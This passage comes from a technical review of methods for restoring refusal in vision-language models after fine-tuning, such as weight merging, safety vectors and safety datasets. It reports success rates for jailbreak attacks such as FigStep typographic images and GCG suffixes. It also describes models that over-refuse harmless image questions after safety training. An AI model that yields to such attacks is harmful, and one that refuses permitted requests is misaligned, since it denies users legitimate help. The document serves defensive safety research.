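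The conclusion for Lingshu holds without CATQA and HEx-PHI, since the model still gains 0.126 on text and nothing on FigStep. HuatuoGPT-Vision gains 0.071 on text and 0.088 on FigStep, so the contrast disappears. The evidence that merging fails against typographic images therefore comes mainly from Lingshu.

Results on two other image attacks, QR (the method used in MM-SafetyBench) and Hades, give some support for a wider contrast. Both attacks put part of the request into the image. Zhao and colleagues ran them only on HarmBench and MedSafetyBench, so the suspect entries do not affect these results. HuatuoGPT-Vision's average over these attacks did not change, and Lingshu's rose by 0.013. Weight editing can still make models refuse image attacks, since adding a safety vector to the same two models raised every FigStep score to at least 0.98.

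Merging may also work less well on disguised text. CARES is a set of medical prompts that includes indirect, obfuscated and role-play requests. Merging raised Lingshu's CARES score from 0.658 to 0.700, a smaller gain than on the direct requests, and left HuatuoGPT-Vision's at about 0.63. However, CARES also tests how models handle ambiguous prompts, so its score doesn't measure refusal alone.

### Accuracy, and how safe the originals were

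Zhao and colleagues conclude that merging generally preserves medical performance or slightly improves it. Seven of their eight accuracy tests are text exams. The conclusion holds on these for HuatuoGPT-Vision, which improved on all seven. Lingshu stayed within two points of its earlier score on five of them but lost 7.8 and 10.4 points on the other two, which are versions of Medbullets, a set of clinical questions.

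The only visual test is VQA-RAD, which asks questions about radiology images, and both models did worse on it after merging. Lingshu fell from 67.4% to 62.5% and HuatuoGPT-Vision from 65.2% to 55.7%. The *Lingshu* paper reports 64.5% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so merged Lingshu appears to be worse than both of its parent models. The two-point gap between merged Lingshu and Qwen is weak evidence, though, because the scores come from separate evaluations, and HuatuoGPT-Vision's score differs by about that much between the two papers.

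The drop in visual accuracy may also explain part of HuatuoGPT-Vision's gain on FigStep. A model that has become worse at reading images may miss the harmful request written in one, and the judge will mark its confused reply as safe. VQA-RAD tests radiology rather than reading, so its scores can't show whether this happened. Testing the merged model on images of harmless written requests would help distinguish refusal from misreading. If the model can still carry out those requests, its safer replies to harmful ones are more likely to be refusals.

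Merging could restore only as much safety as the original model had. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ASR for unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B of 14.3% without an attack and 54.0% under FigStep. If Lingshu's original did about as badly on Zhao and colleagues' requests, about half of the typographic attacks would still succeed even after a complete return to its weights. That would still be much safer than merged Lingshu, whose ASR under FigStep was about 75%. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but a weak original probably isn't the whole reason merging failed to help.

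### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have varied λ between a LLaVA-style VLM and its text chat model and measured refusal at each step. Several come near it:

- Ratzlaff and colleagues merged LLaVA models with their original text models, but they tested reasoning.
- *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) interpolates between a multimodal model and a text-only one, also to preserve language ability.
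- Lee and colleagues did measure safety, but they merged two VLMs that had each received further training after visual instruction tuning.

For text, only the curve's endpoints are available. With LLaMA-2 Chat as the original, the ASR is 54.4% at λ = 0 and 10.4% at λ = 1. If the ASR fell linearly, averaging the two models equally would give 32.4%. Farn and colleagues' best results suggest it could fall faster, but Lingshu's modest gains on text are a reason for caution.

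For images, the only available result is the starting point, an average ASR of 96.2%. Near λ = 1, the ASR might fall only because the model no longer understands the pictures, so an experiment would also need to measure visual accuracy at every value of λ. It would require no training because LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna 1.5 are both public, and nine merges would cover λ from 0.1 to 0.9.

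## Does adding a safety vector restore more?

Zhao and colleagues found that a safety vector restored far more refusal in Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B than interpolation did, including refusal of requests written into images. Adding the vector at a fixed strength also damaged the models' medical knowledge. Searching for better coefficients avoided most of that damage, though probably for a simpler reason than Zhao and colleagues give.

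### RESTA, the method for text models

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced the method for text models under the name RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic). They treat the damage from fine-tuning as a step backwards along the safety vector:

fine-tuned = ideal − c · (aligned − unaligned)

Here "ideal" is a model that learned the task without losing any safety, and c is how much safety was lost. Adding the safety vector with strength β changes the last coefficient to c − β, so the damage disappears when β equals c. In practice nobody knows c, and the damage may not lie along this one direction.

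Bhardwaj and colleagues made the unaligned model by briefly training the aligned model to comply with harmful requests, which weakens refusal and leaves most other abilities unchanged. Adding the resulting safety vector amounts to subtracting the effect of that training. They didn't use a checkpoint from before alignment, because alignment training usually teaches helpfulness together with refusal, and the difference between that checkpoint and the aligned model would contain both.

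RESTA's developers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on five harmless datasets (general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, code, and mathematics), then applied RESTA at a strength of 0.5 throughout. GPT-4 judged the replies to CATQA, a set of harmful questions they wrote for the study. With LoRA fine-tuning, the safety vector lowered the average ASR from 33.6% to 13.2%. With full fine-tuning, it lowered the average from 22.2% to 4.7%, close to the original chat model's 2.2%. Applying DARE to the fine-tuning changes before adding the vector lowered these rates by at most about one more percentage point.

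Bhardwaj and colleagues had also used some of the CATQA questions to make the unaligned model, so these results could overstate the vector's effect. But the vector worked just as well on HarmfulQA, whose topics don't overlap with CATQA's. The average ASR there fell from 18.2% to 5.9% with LoRA and from 10.6% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. The vector worked less well across languages. On the CATQA questions in Vietnamese, it lowered the LoRA models' ASR from 53.6% to 27.4%, still well above the original model's 10.2%.

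Adding the safety vector lowered scores by at most 1.3 percentage points on any of the task tests. The model fine-tuned in Chinese was also tested with the vector at different strengths, and its task performance stayed close to its earlier level up to β = 1.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) found a much worse trade-off in *TRACE*. They applied RESTA to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B after deliberately training the models on harmful data, which is a harsher test than visual instruction tuning. RESTA raised Llama's share of safe replies from 18% to 99% after training on one harmful dataset, but left it at 15% and 8% after two others. Qwen's share never exceeded 10%. *EnchTable* (2025), a later method that distils the safety vector and tries to limit interference during the merge, did little better in the same test.

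Raising the strength of RESTA's vector increased one harmfully trained model's share of safe replies from 10.5% to 74.4%, but at that strength the score of another model, fine-tuned to summarise conversations, fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. Li, He and colleagues then replaced RESTA's vector with one trained to restore refusal in progressively more damaged copies of the original model. Adding this vector in the same way gave 97.8% safe replies and a summarising score of 46.3%. The difference between an aligned and an unaligned model is therefore not necessarily the best vector to add, but training a better one loses much of the simplicity of merging.

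### How the medical method combines two vectors

RESTA starts from the fine-tuned model. Zhao and colleagues start from the original and add two vectors to it, one for safety and one for medical skill. For Lingshu, the original is the earlier VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They make an unaligned copy of the original, again with harmful training data, and compute

v_s = original − unaligned

v_m = medical − original

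The two vectors may point partly in opposite directions, in which case adding safety removes medical skill. Zhao and colleagues therefore use Gram-Schmidt projection, which removes from the safety vector any part that runs parallel to the medical one:

v_s⊥ = v_s − [(v_s · v_m) / ‖v_m‖²] · v_m

Suppose a model had only two weights, with medical vector v_m = (4, 3) and safety vector v_s = (−7, 1). The dot product v_s · v_m is −28 + 3 = −25, and ‖v_m‖² is 16 + 9 = 25, so the fraction (v_s · v_m)/‖v_m‖² is −1. The projected safety vector is (−7, 1) + (4, 3) = (−3, 4), which is at right angles to the medical vector.

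Without the projection, adding both vectors to the original would change its weights by (4, 3) + (−7, 1) = (−3, 4), leaving no movement in the medical direction. With the projection, the total change is (4, 3) + (−3, 4) = (1, 7), which contains the full medical movement.

The next step scales both vectors to length 1, giving (−0.6, 0.8) for safety and (0.8, 0.6) for medicine. Each coefficient then measures how far the model moves in that direction:

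merged = original + β · (safety vector of length 1) + m · (medical vector of length 1)

In the example, setting m = 5 restores the whole medical change. Zhao and colleagues write α for the safety coefficient and β for the medical one, but here β still means the strength of the safety vector.

To choose the coefficients, they use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a search method that needs no gradients. It draws a batch of candidate coefficients from a normal distribution, builds a merged model from each and tests it. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the candidates that did best, and draws again. The score that it tries to maximise is a joint reward,

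R = w₁ · medical accuracy + w₂ · safety score

measured on validation questions. With equal weights, a model with a medical accuracy of 0.70 and a safety score of 0.90 gets the same reward as one with 0.60 and 1.00. The choice of w₁ and w₂ therefore decides how much medical skill the search may give up for safety, and Zhao and colleagues don't report it.

### What the projection contributes

The projection makes the two coefficients easier to interpret, but it adds no new models to the search. Zhao and colleagues argue that it protects medical skill by letting the coefficients work independently. However, any merge of the projected vectors is also a merge of the raw ones with different coefficients. In the example, the change (1, 7) is also 2 · (4, 3) + (−7, 1). A search that can set both coefficients freely could therefore reach the same model without projection, even when each layer has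 its own pair.

The projection might still help CMA-ES find a good model sooner. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the search without it, so there is no evidence either way.

The same geometry helps explain how the search compares with simpler methods. Interpolating with the original model is the same as setting the safety coefficient to zero. RESTA keeps the whole medical vector and adds a fixed multiple of the raw safety vector. If the RESTA baseline used the same unaligned model, the search could have found that combination too, and the two methods differ only in their coefficients. Zhao and colleagues don't report which multiple they used for RESTA or how other multiples performed, so plain RESTA with a smaller multiple might have done nearly as well as the searched combination.

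Two weight changes at right angles don't necessarily affect separate abilities, either. Networks are nonlinear, so a change at right angles to the medical vector can still disturb the computations that medical answers depend on. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a separation in five text models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one experiment, they fine-tuned aligned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the main directions of the models' alignment training.

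Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together, and removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness by a similar amount with less loss of accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the changes from mathematical and harmful training overlapped more with each other than either did with the changes from alignment training. They studied sets of directions in text models, so their results don't rule out that projecting out a single vector helps a medical VLM, but they make it unlikely that geometry alone can separate safety from skill.

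### Results for the two medical VLMs

Zhao and colleagues ran the search in two versions, one with a single pair of coefficients for the whole model and one with a separate pair for each layer. The table shows both for Lingshu-7B. The first three rows are safety scores and the rest are accuracies, so higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before repair | RESTA | Search, one pair | Search, one pair per layer |
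|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, text | 0.475 | 0.998 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| HarmBench, FigStep | 0.238 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| MedSafetyBench, FigStep | 0.347 | 0.998 | 0.789 | 0.993 |
| MedQA-MCMLE (Chinese exam) | 0.751 | 0.321 | 0.746 | 0.736 |
| CMExam (Chinese exam) | 0.672 | 0.483 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| MedQA-USMLE (US exam) | 0.635 | 0.585 | 0.622 | 0.642 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 0.674 | 0.614 | 0.663 | 0.581 |

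RESTA made Lingshu refuse nearly every harmful request on HarmBench, whether the request was text or a typographic image. Plain interpolation had reached refusal rates of only 0.610 on text and 0.258 on images. But RESTA also lowered accuracy on all eight medical tests, including a drop from 75.1% to 32.1% on MedQA-MCMLE. The search with one pair of coefficients was somewhat less safe than RESTA, by about nine points on HarmBench text, but kept almost all of the medical accuracy.

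The two methods were closer on HuatuoGPT-Vision. RESTA raised the model's HarmBench score from 0.295 to 0.858 on text and from 0.203 to 0.990 on FigStep, while the searched combination reached 0.895 and 1.000. The searched combination also preserved more accuracy on all seven text exams, including MedQA-MCMLE, where it scored 70.4% against RESTA's 61.3%. It did slightly worse on VQA-RAD, scoring 62.8% against RESTA's 63.9%, where the model originally scored 65.2%.

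Unlike interpolation, a safety vector isn't limited by how safe the original model was. Subtracting the effect of harmful training can make a model refuse more than its original ever did, which matters for Lingshu because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was itself weak against FigStep. (A model that refused everything would also score 1.000.)

The results are also relevant to whether refusal learned from text can carry over to images. The Lingshu results can't settle this, because Lingshu's safety vector came from a model that had already learned to process images. HuatuoGPT-Vision would be a better test if its vector came from its text-only backbone, but Zhao and colleagues don't say whether it did.

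### One pair of coefficients, or one pair per layer

Zhao and colleagues present layer-wise control as central to their method, arguing that different layers have different functions. But the Lingshu results in their main comparison are identical to those of the version with a single pair, so layer-wise control did not contribute to the good balance between safety and accuracy in that comparison.

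Giving each layer its own pair raised nearly all the safety scores to at least 0.98. On the seven text exams, accuracy changed by two points or less compared with the single pair. On VQA-RAD it fell from 66.3% to 58.1%, which is 37 fewer correct answers out of 451. That is a serious loss for a model meant to interpret medical images, though Zhao and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal and recommend the layer-wise version where safety matters most.

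It could have several causes. A 28-layer model has 56 coefficients to tune instead of two, so the search can more easily overfit its validation questions. If those questions were mostly text, as seven of the eight accuracy tests are, the reward would also barely fall when the model lost visual skill. Or the reward may have favoured safety. Rerunning the search with more image questions in the validation set would help distinguish these explanations.

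### How much the search matters

To test whether the search was necessary, Zhao and colleagues built three merged Lingshu models, each using a random set of coefficients from the search's first round, before any selection. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three models.

| Test | Random coefficients | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, text (safety) | 0.631 ± 0.308 | 0.905 |
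| MedSafetyBench, FigStep (safety) | 0.833 ± 0.289 | 0.789 |
| MedQA-MCMLE (accuracy) | 0.440 ± 0.274 | 0.746 |
| VQA-RAD (accuracy) | 0.599 ± 0.072 | 0.663 |

With only three models and such large spreads, the means are a poor guide to how a typical random choice would perform. The MedSafetyBench mean and spread fit only one set of results, two models at 1.000 and one at 0.500, because no score can exceed 1. On five of the 15 safety tests, the random models were on average safer than the searched one, but they did worse on all eight medical tests. High safety scores seem easy to get with these vectors, and the search mainly helps preserve medical skill.

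The experiment shows that carelessly chosen coefficients can ruin the model, but it doesn't show that a developer needs CMA-ES to choose them well. With only two coefficients, trying every combination of ten values for each takes 100 merges, and a coarser grid followed by a finer one takes fewer. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their search with either method.

The paper's claim that the method needs no additional domain-specific data is true only of training the final model. The search scores every candidate on medical questions, general safety requests and medical safety requests, and making the unaligned model requires harmful training examples. A developer in another field would need equivalent validation sets.

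The search also takes more compute for larger models, because it has to build and test a complete merged model for every candidate. All the models in the study have 7 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the search is practical at 70 billion or more.

### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

SPECTRA (spectral refusal alignment) makes a narrower change and needs no unaligned model. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, begin with activations, the intermediate values that a model computes while it processes a prompt. They average the original model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a refusal direction r. They then change weight matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

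W′ = W + α · r · rᵀ · Π · W

Π is a filter that keeps the directions in which the layer's output is strongest on harmful prompts. The new weights amplify whatever part of the filtered output already points toward refusal, and α sets by how much. If r has length 1 and α is 0.1, an output with a filtered component of 2 along r gains another 0.2, and an output with no such component stays the same. The filter is fairly loose, since it kept between half and three quarters of all directions for the Llama 2 models.

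Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on text versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. On harmful financial requests, it cut the ASR from 71.8% to 7.0% for the finance version of Gemma 2, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for the finance version of Llama 2. Accuracy in each model's own field changed by less than four points. Against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request, the method cut the ASR from 36% to 0% for the medical version of Gemma 2, but only from 66% to 43% for the legal version of Llama 2.

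In a preliminary test on the medical Llama 2 model without the filter, the original model's refusal direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. Adding the original's direction lowered the GCG rate from 31% to 4%, while adding the fine-tuned model's at the same layer lowered it only to 25%. SPECTRA needs no training, but it needs harmful and harmless prompts, and Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength and the filter for each model.

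They didn't test any VLMs, where adding a safety vector may also cause refusals of safe images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed refusal directions from text in three recent VLMs and amplified them while the models described images, without changing any weights. In most layers this made the models refuse harmful images more often than safe ones, so a direction learned from text carries over to images. But the activations for images tended to point toward refusal whatever the image showed, and amplifying the direction at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images.

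D'Incà and colleagues reduced this effect by first subtracting the average activation for images of random colours, which separated harmful from safe images more clearly. SPECTRA also amplifies whatever already points toward refusal but has no such correction, so a version for VLMs would probably need one.

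## What if the safe partner is a vision-language model trained on safety data?

Lee and colleagues, who measured how much refusal LLaMA-2 Chat loses in visual training, also proposed a merge as the remedy. They merged two VLMs, one of which had just been trained to refuse harmful requests about images. The merged VLM gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests, on text and on images, and kept most of its visual accuracy. Because neither model was the original chat model, this result does not show that moving a VLM back toward its original chat model restores refusal.

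### Two partners trained from the same VLM

Both partners started as the VLM that Lee and colleagues had built from LLaMA-2 Chat 7B with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe.

To make the safe partner, they trained this VLM further on VLGuard, a safety dataset from Zong and colleagues. VLGuard has 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful. Each harmful image has one instruction, paired with a refusal. Each harmless image has two instructions, an acceptable one paired with an answer and an unsafe one paired with a refusal, which gives about 3,000 pairs. GPT-4V wrote the instructions and the replies. After this training, the VLM's ASR was 0.7% on text and 0.7% on images.

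To make the visual partner, they trained the same VLM on WildVision-Chat-46k, a set of conversations about images. The resulting model performed much like the unrepaired VLM. Its average on the three visual tests (MMBench, MME and SEED-Bench) rose from 64.3% to 64.4%, and its mean ASR over text and images fell from 75.3% to 71.1%.

### The formula and the choice of 0.4

The merge is a plain weighted average:

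merged = α · safe partner + (1 − α) · visual partner

Let s be the change in weights from VLGuard training and c the change from the extra image conversations. Since both partners started from the same VLM, the formula can also be written as

merged = VLM + α · s + (1 − α) · c

The merge keeps all of the VLM's own weights, including the changes from visual instruction tuning. It doesn't move the backbone back toward LLaMA-2 Chat, so α is not a merge share as λ is. The merge shrinks the changes from safety training to a fraction α of their size and adds part of the changes from chat training. If c matters as little as the visual partner's scores suggest, the result is close to interpolating the safe partner back toward the VLM it came from. Lee and colleagues didn't test that simpler merge, so it is unclear whether adding the chat training was necessary.

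Lee and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and scored each merged model by averaging its visual accuracy and its safety score, with text and images counting equally toward safety. As α increased, safety rose and visual accuracy fell. The combined score was highest at α = 0.4, where the merged model had an ASR of 0.31% on text and 0.72% on images, giving a safety score of 99.5%. Its average visual accuracy was 61.6%, so its combined score was 80.5, compared with 70.8 for the safe partner and 46.7 for the visual partner. They appear to have chosen α on the tests they report, which slightly inflates the merged model's score, but picking the best of nine values can't explain a lead of almost ten points.

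The effect on refusal was far larger than the safe partner's share of the weights would suggest. If ASR averaged the way the weights do, the merged model's mean ASR would be about 43%, but it was 0.5%. Two fifths of the change from VLGuard training produced nearly all of its refusals. Interpolating Lingshu toward its original, by contrast, barely changed its responses to typographic images. Evidently, a small share of a partner that refuses image requests can increase refusals far more than a share of one that doesn't.

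### The alternatives in the same study

Lee and colleagues compared the merge with four ways of training a VLM to be safer. The first mixed VLGuard into the data for visual instruction tuning. The second applied VLGuard after that tuning, which is how they made the safe partner. The third used preference optimisation with SafeRLHF, a text-only dataset, and the fourth used it with SPA-VL, whose questions come with images.

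The preference experiments use Tulu 2 7B instead, because LLaMA-2 Chat had already received preference training. The last three rows of the table therefore come from a different backbone with a different starting point.

| Model | Text ASR | Image ASR | Visual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM from LLaMA-2 Chat | 54.4% | 96.2% | 64.3% |
| VLGuard mixed into visual training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 64.1% |
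| VLGuard afterwards (safe partner) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 42.3% |
| Merged model | 0.3% | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| VLM from Tulu 2 | 64.7% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
| Preference training on SafeRLHF | 40.9% | 90.8% | 63.4% |
| Preference training on SPA-VL | 19.5% | 14.0% | 61.3% |

Mixing VLGuard into visual training barely reduced visual accuracy, and the resulting model gave no harmful answers on FigStep. On text, it remained much less safe than LLaMA-2 Chat. On SIUO, where the image and the text are each harmless on their own, its ASR was still 39.5%, compared with 7.2% when VLGuard training followed visual training. Its average ASR on images is low despite this because MM-SafetyBench dominates the average. Lee and colleagues give no separate SIUO figure for the merged model, so it could have a similar weakness despite its 0.72% image average.

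Preference training on SPA-VL gave a more balanced result than mixing. The resulting model had about the same average visual score as the merged model but gave many more harmful answers.

The merge looks best in the table, but it required both rounds of fine-tuning and then the sweep over α. Each visual evaluation took about 90 minutes on four A100 processors, so testing nine values of α would take about 14 hours, far longer than the safety training itself.

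### How much visual skill was there to repair?

On the visual tests, the merged model's advantage over its safe partner is 19.3 points. Nearly all of it may come from one test.

| Test | VLM before safety training | Safe partner |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 65.3% | 60.1% |
| SEED-Bench | 67.1% | 64.3% |
| MME | 61.2% | 2.01% |

Most of the safe partner's replies to MME's yes-or-no questions probably contained no usable yes or no, which would explain its score of 2%. A model that ignored the pictures and guessed would score about 50%. To reach 2% by giving wrong answers, a model would have to work out the right answer nearly every time and then give the opposite. Lee and colleagues parsed each reply and counted exact matches, so a reply in the wrong form scored zero even if the model had interpreted the picture correctly.

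VLGuard training could produce such replies in two ways. Answers to acceptable questions in its training set average 37 words, so the model may have learned to write full sentences instead of the short answers that the parser needed. Or the model may have refused to answer. In one of Lee and colleagues' sample conversations, someone asks how the landscape in a photograph might have formed. The safe partner replies only that it cannot assist, while the merged model discusses volcanic activity and tectonic forces.

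Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, traced a similar drop in newer models to refusals. When they trained Qwen2-VL-7B on VLGuard, its score on the multi-image part of MMT-Bench, another visual test, fell from 62.9% to 45.8%. On the questions that VLGuard-trained models failed, most replies began with "I'm sorry". The trained Qwen model also refused 42% of a set of harmless instructions when they came with a blank white image, compared with 18% without an image.

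General refusal doesn't fully explain the MME score, however, because the safe partner still answered most questions on MMBench and SEED-Bench correctly. Something specific to yes-or-no questions must have triggered the failure. Without the replies, it isn't possible to tell whether they were refusals or long answers.

Under either explanation, the safe partner had probably kept most of its ability to interpret images. If its MME score had stayed at 61.2%, its visual average would have been 61.9%, slightly above the merged model's 61.6%. If its MME score had dropped by four points, the average drop on the other two tests, its visual average would have been 60.5%, and the merge would have gained about one point instead of 19. Lee and colleagues report only an average for the merged model, so readers can't check this test by test. Still, the merge seems mostly to have repaired a failure that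 safety training had caused, and to have recovered little visual skill beyond that.

Mixing ordinary examples into the safety data may be an easier way to avoid the failure. Zong and colleagues had already advised developers to do this with VLGuard, because training on VLGuard alone made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse too many harmless questions. When they added 5,000 samples from LLaVA's own training data, the model's ASR on FigStep fell from 90.4% to zero, and its average on two visual tests rose slightly, from 61.4% to 62.8%. Neither test was MME, so a failure on yes-or-no questions could have gone unnoticed. Lee and colleagues don't mention adding such data when training their safe partner. Their study most needs a comparison with a version trained this way, since it might match the merged model without any merging.

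Ding and colleagues instead replaced VLGuard's refusals with replies in which a larger model first reasons about why the request is unsafe. Qwen2-VL trained on the rewritten version scored 61.8% on MMT-Bench, close to its original 62.9%, and its ASR on FigStep was 0.2%.

### Other merge methods and other partners

Lee and colleagues repeated the merge with TIES and DARE, and with a VLM built on Tulu 2 as the visual partner. They also merged the already merged model with the Tulu 2 VLM.

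| Merge | Text ASR | Image ASR | Visual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (α = 0.4) | 0.31% | 0.72% | 61.6% |
| TIES | 0.37% | 1.76% | 60.7% |
| DARE | 0.93% | 1.37% | 61.1% |
| Safe partner + Tulu 2 VLM | 1.22% | 1.79% | 61.6% |
| Merged model + Tulu 2 VLM | 1.09% | 0.98% | 63.2% |

The differences are small, and Lee and colleagues don't report how much TIES trimmed, how many entries DARE dropped, or each model's share in the merges with Tulu 2. The plain average did at least as well as the more elaborate methods on every measure, so a developer has little reason to use them here.

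The repeated merge had the highest combined score, 81.1. It is also the most surprising result, because the ASR stayed at about 1% even though each merge dilutes the safety training further. If the second merge used equal shares, only a fifth of the original change from VLGuard training would remain in the weights.

Merging worked less well in a repetition with Vicuna 1.5 7B as the original chat model. The merged model was again very safe, with an ASR of 0.79% on text and 1.12% on images. But its visual average was only 49.4%, compared with 39.9% for the safe partner and 61.9% for the visual partner. The merge therefore recovered 43% of the gap between its partners, compared with 87% for LLaMA-2 Chat. Perhaps it only partly repaired the failure on yes-or-no questions, though there are no separate test scores to confirm this. Lee and colleagues conclude that merging has consistent effects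 whatever the underlying language model. Their results support this for safety but not for visual accuracy. They are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they note that merging depends on the quality and compatibility of the partners.

### Where the image refusals came from

The merged model's refusals seem to come from VLGuard, judging by their wording. They open with VLGuard's stock phrase, "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", for both plain text and images. In the samples, LLaMA-2 Chat typically refuses by saying that it is "just an AI" and suggesting something harmless instead.

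Most of the results across datasets indicate that a VLM needs safety data with images to be safe on images. SafeRLHF, which is text-only, lowered the Tulu 2 VLM's text ASR by 24 points but its image ASR by less than five, whereas SPA-VL, which includes images, lowered the image ASR by 81. Zong and colleagues found the same contrast in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where text-only safety data eliminated harmful answers to blunt text requests but left the ASR on FigStep at 87.0%. VLGuard, which also includes images, reduced it to zero.

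Ding and colleagues report an exception. After they fine-tuned three VLMs on text from SafeRLHF, the ASR on FigStep fell from 50.0% to 3.6% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 58.5% to 18.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B, but only from 38.8% to 30.6% for InternVL2.5-8B. Refusal learned from text can therefore carry over to typographic images in some models, so a merge with a text-only partner could work on those images too. Lee and colleagues' merge is not evidence that such a merge would work, because their safe partner had already learned to refuse image requests. The averaging combined those refusals with a visual partner that still answered questions in the expected form.

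The results of this method also depend on the quality of the safety dataset. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found that VLMs trained on VLGuard partly learn to associate refusal with superficial wording in the questions. This makes their safety less reliable than the test scores suggest and leads to more needless refusals. Averaging the weights may weaken such associations, but Lee and colleagues didn't test for them.

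## What does merging cost on visual benchmarks?

Moving a VLM's language weights slightly back toward the original model's reduces visual accuracy only a little, but moving them far can leave the VLM unable to give a usable answer to simple questions about a photograph. Most measurements of this loss come from researchers who merged text weights back to recover language skills, such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, rather than safety. None of the experiments on LLaVA and Qwen models described below tested refusal. Zhao and colleagues did measure refusal and visual accuracy after the same interpolation, and their two medical VLMs lost about 5 and 10 points on VQA-RAD.

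### The cost at different merge shares

Ratzlaff and colleagues tested the widest range of merge shares. They merged LLaVA-1.6-Mistral with the original Mistral model and evaluated the results on eight language tasks and five visual ones. In the table, α is the merge share for every weight that survived trimming. GQA contains questions about objects and their relations in photographs, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own pictures. The maximum MME perception score is 2,000.

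| α | Language average | GQA | VizWiz | MMBench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (VLM) | 56.0% | 55.1% | 51.3% | 40.6% | 1,511 |
| 0.05 | 58.2% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 66.3% | 1,490 |
| 0.1 | 59.3% | 59.8% | 64.4% | 62.9% | 1,421 |
| 0.5 | 58.8% | 14.1% | 13.4% | 46.3% | 1,080 |
| 0.9 | 58.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 37.2% | 952 |

The original Mistral model averages 58.5% on the language tasks, so a share of 0.1 was enough to recover the full average loss from visual training. Larger shares didn't improve that average and ruined the answers on GQA and VizWiz. If refusal also returned at a share of 0.1, a developer could stop there and lose very little visual accuracy, but nobody has tested this on the same models.

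The visual gains at small shares look suspiciously large. Mixing in 5% of the original weights raises the MMBench score by 26 points. Probably the unmerged score is wrong, or the scoring program rejected the format of some answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B shows a similar anomaly. Ratzlaff and colleagues report an MMBench score of 50.2% for it before merging, while Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PlaM*, measured 64.0% for the same model. The two teams' GQA scores agree to within 0.1 points.

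The results for LLaVA-1.6 built on Vicuna are easier to believe. At a share of 0.05, it improved on all five visual tests, including by 1.5 points on GQA and 1.3 on MMBench. At 0.1, it scored lower than before merging on GQA, MMBench and MME perception. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that visual questions also need language reasoning, so a little of the original model can help with both visual questions and language reasoning. They didn't try shares above 0.1 with the Vicuna models.

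### Why the cost rises with the share

Merging undoes changes in the backbone that the projector had adapted to. Take one linear layer with original weights W₀, to which visual training added a change Δ. For an image token h, the VLM computes (W₀ + Δ)·h. After a merge with share λ, the layer computes

(W₀ + (1 − λ)Δ)·h = (W₀ + Δ)·h − λ·Δ·h

The projector still produces tokens suited to the full weight change Δ, so the merged layer's output is off by λ·Δ·h. This error is proportional to λ within one layer, but errors can build up through the network because the next layer receives the altered output and also loses part of its own change. Text tokens undergo the same shift toward the original model, but that model handled text well, whereas it never learned to handle image tokens.

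Small shares of the chat model may lower scores so little because training left the VLM near a minimum of its loss on image tasks. The slope there is close to zero, so the loss would grow roughly with λ², and doubling a small share would quadruple the drop in score. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's MME perception score fits this at first, falling by 21 points at a share of 0.05 and 90 at 0.1. The pattern breaks down well before 0.5, where it would predict a drop of more than 2,200 points and the actual drop was 432.

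In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) tested the endpoint, λ = 1. They restored the original weights of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in the LLaVA models built on them, keeping the LLaVA projectors. The average score on six visual benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 48.6% for Llama 3 and from 63.1% to 32.5% for Mistral.

These losses varied widely. With its original weights, Llama 3 still scored 73.2% on the English MMBench, compared with 81.2% for the VLM. It can still use images, probably because developers first trained the projector to work with the frozen original backbone. On GQA, however, Llama 3's score fell from 66.0% to 37.2%, and Mistral's fell from 64.8% to 3.4%. Mistral also scored zero on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would earn some points.

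A score of zero suggests that the replies were unusable, regardless of what the model could see in the picture. Yu and Ananiadou read the failures on ScienceQA and found that the model mainly either declined to answer, for instance with "I cannot directly see the image or the answer choices", or made up an answer that wasn't among the options. GQA and ScienceQA account for about two thirds of the total visual loss in both models, so much of the measured loss at λ = 1 may come from the form of the replies. Declining to answer in this way could also inflate a safety score, because a judge would mark such a reply to a harmful request as safe.

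### Keeping the weights that changed most

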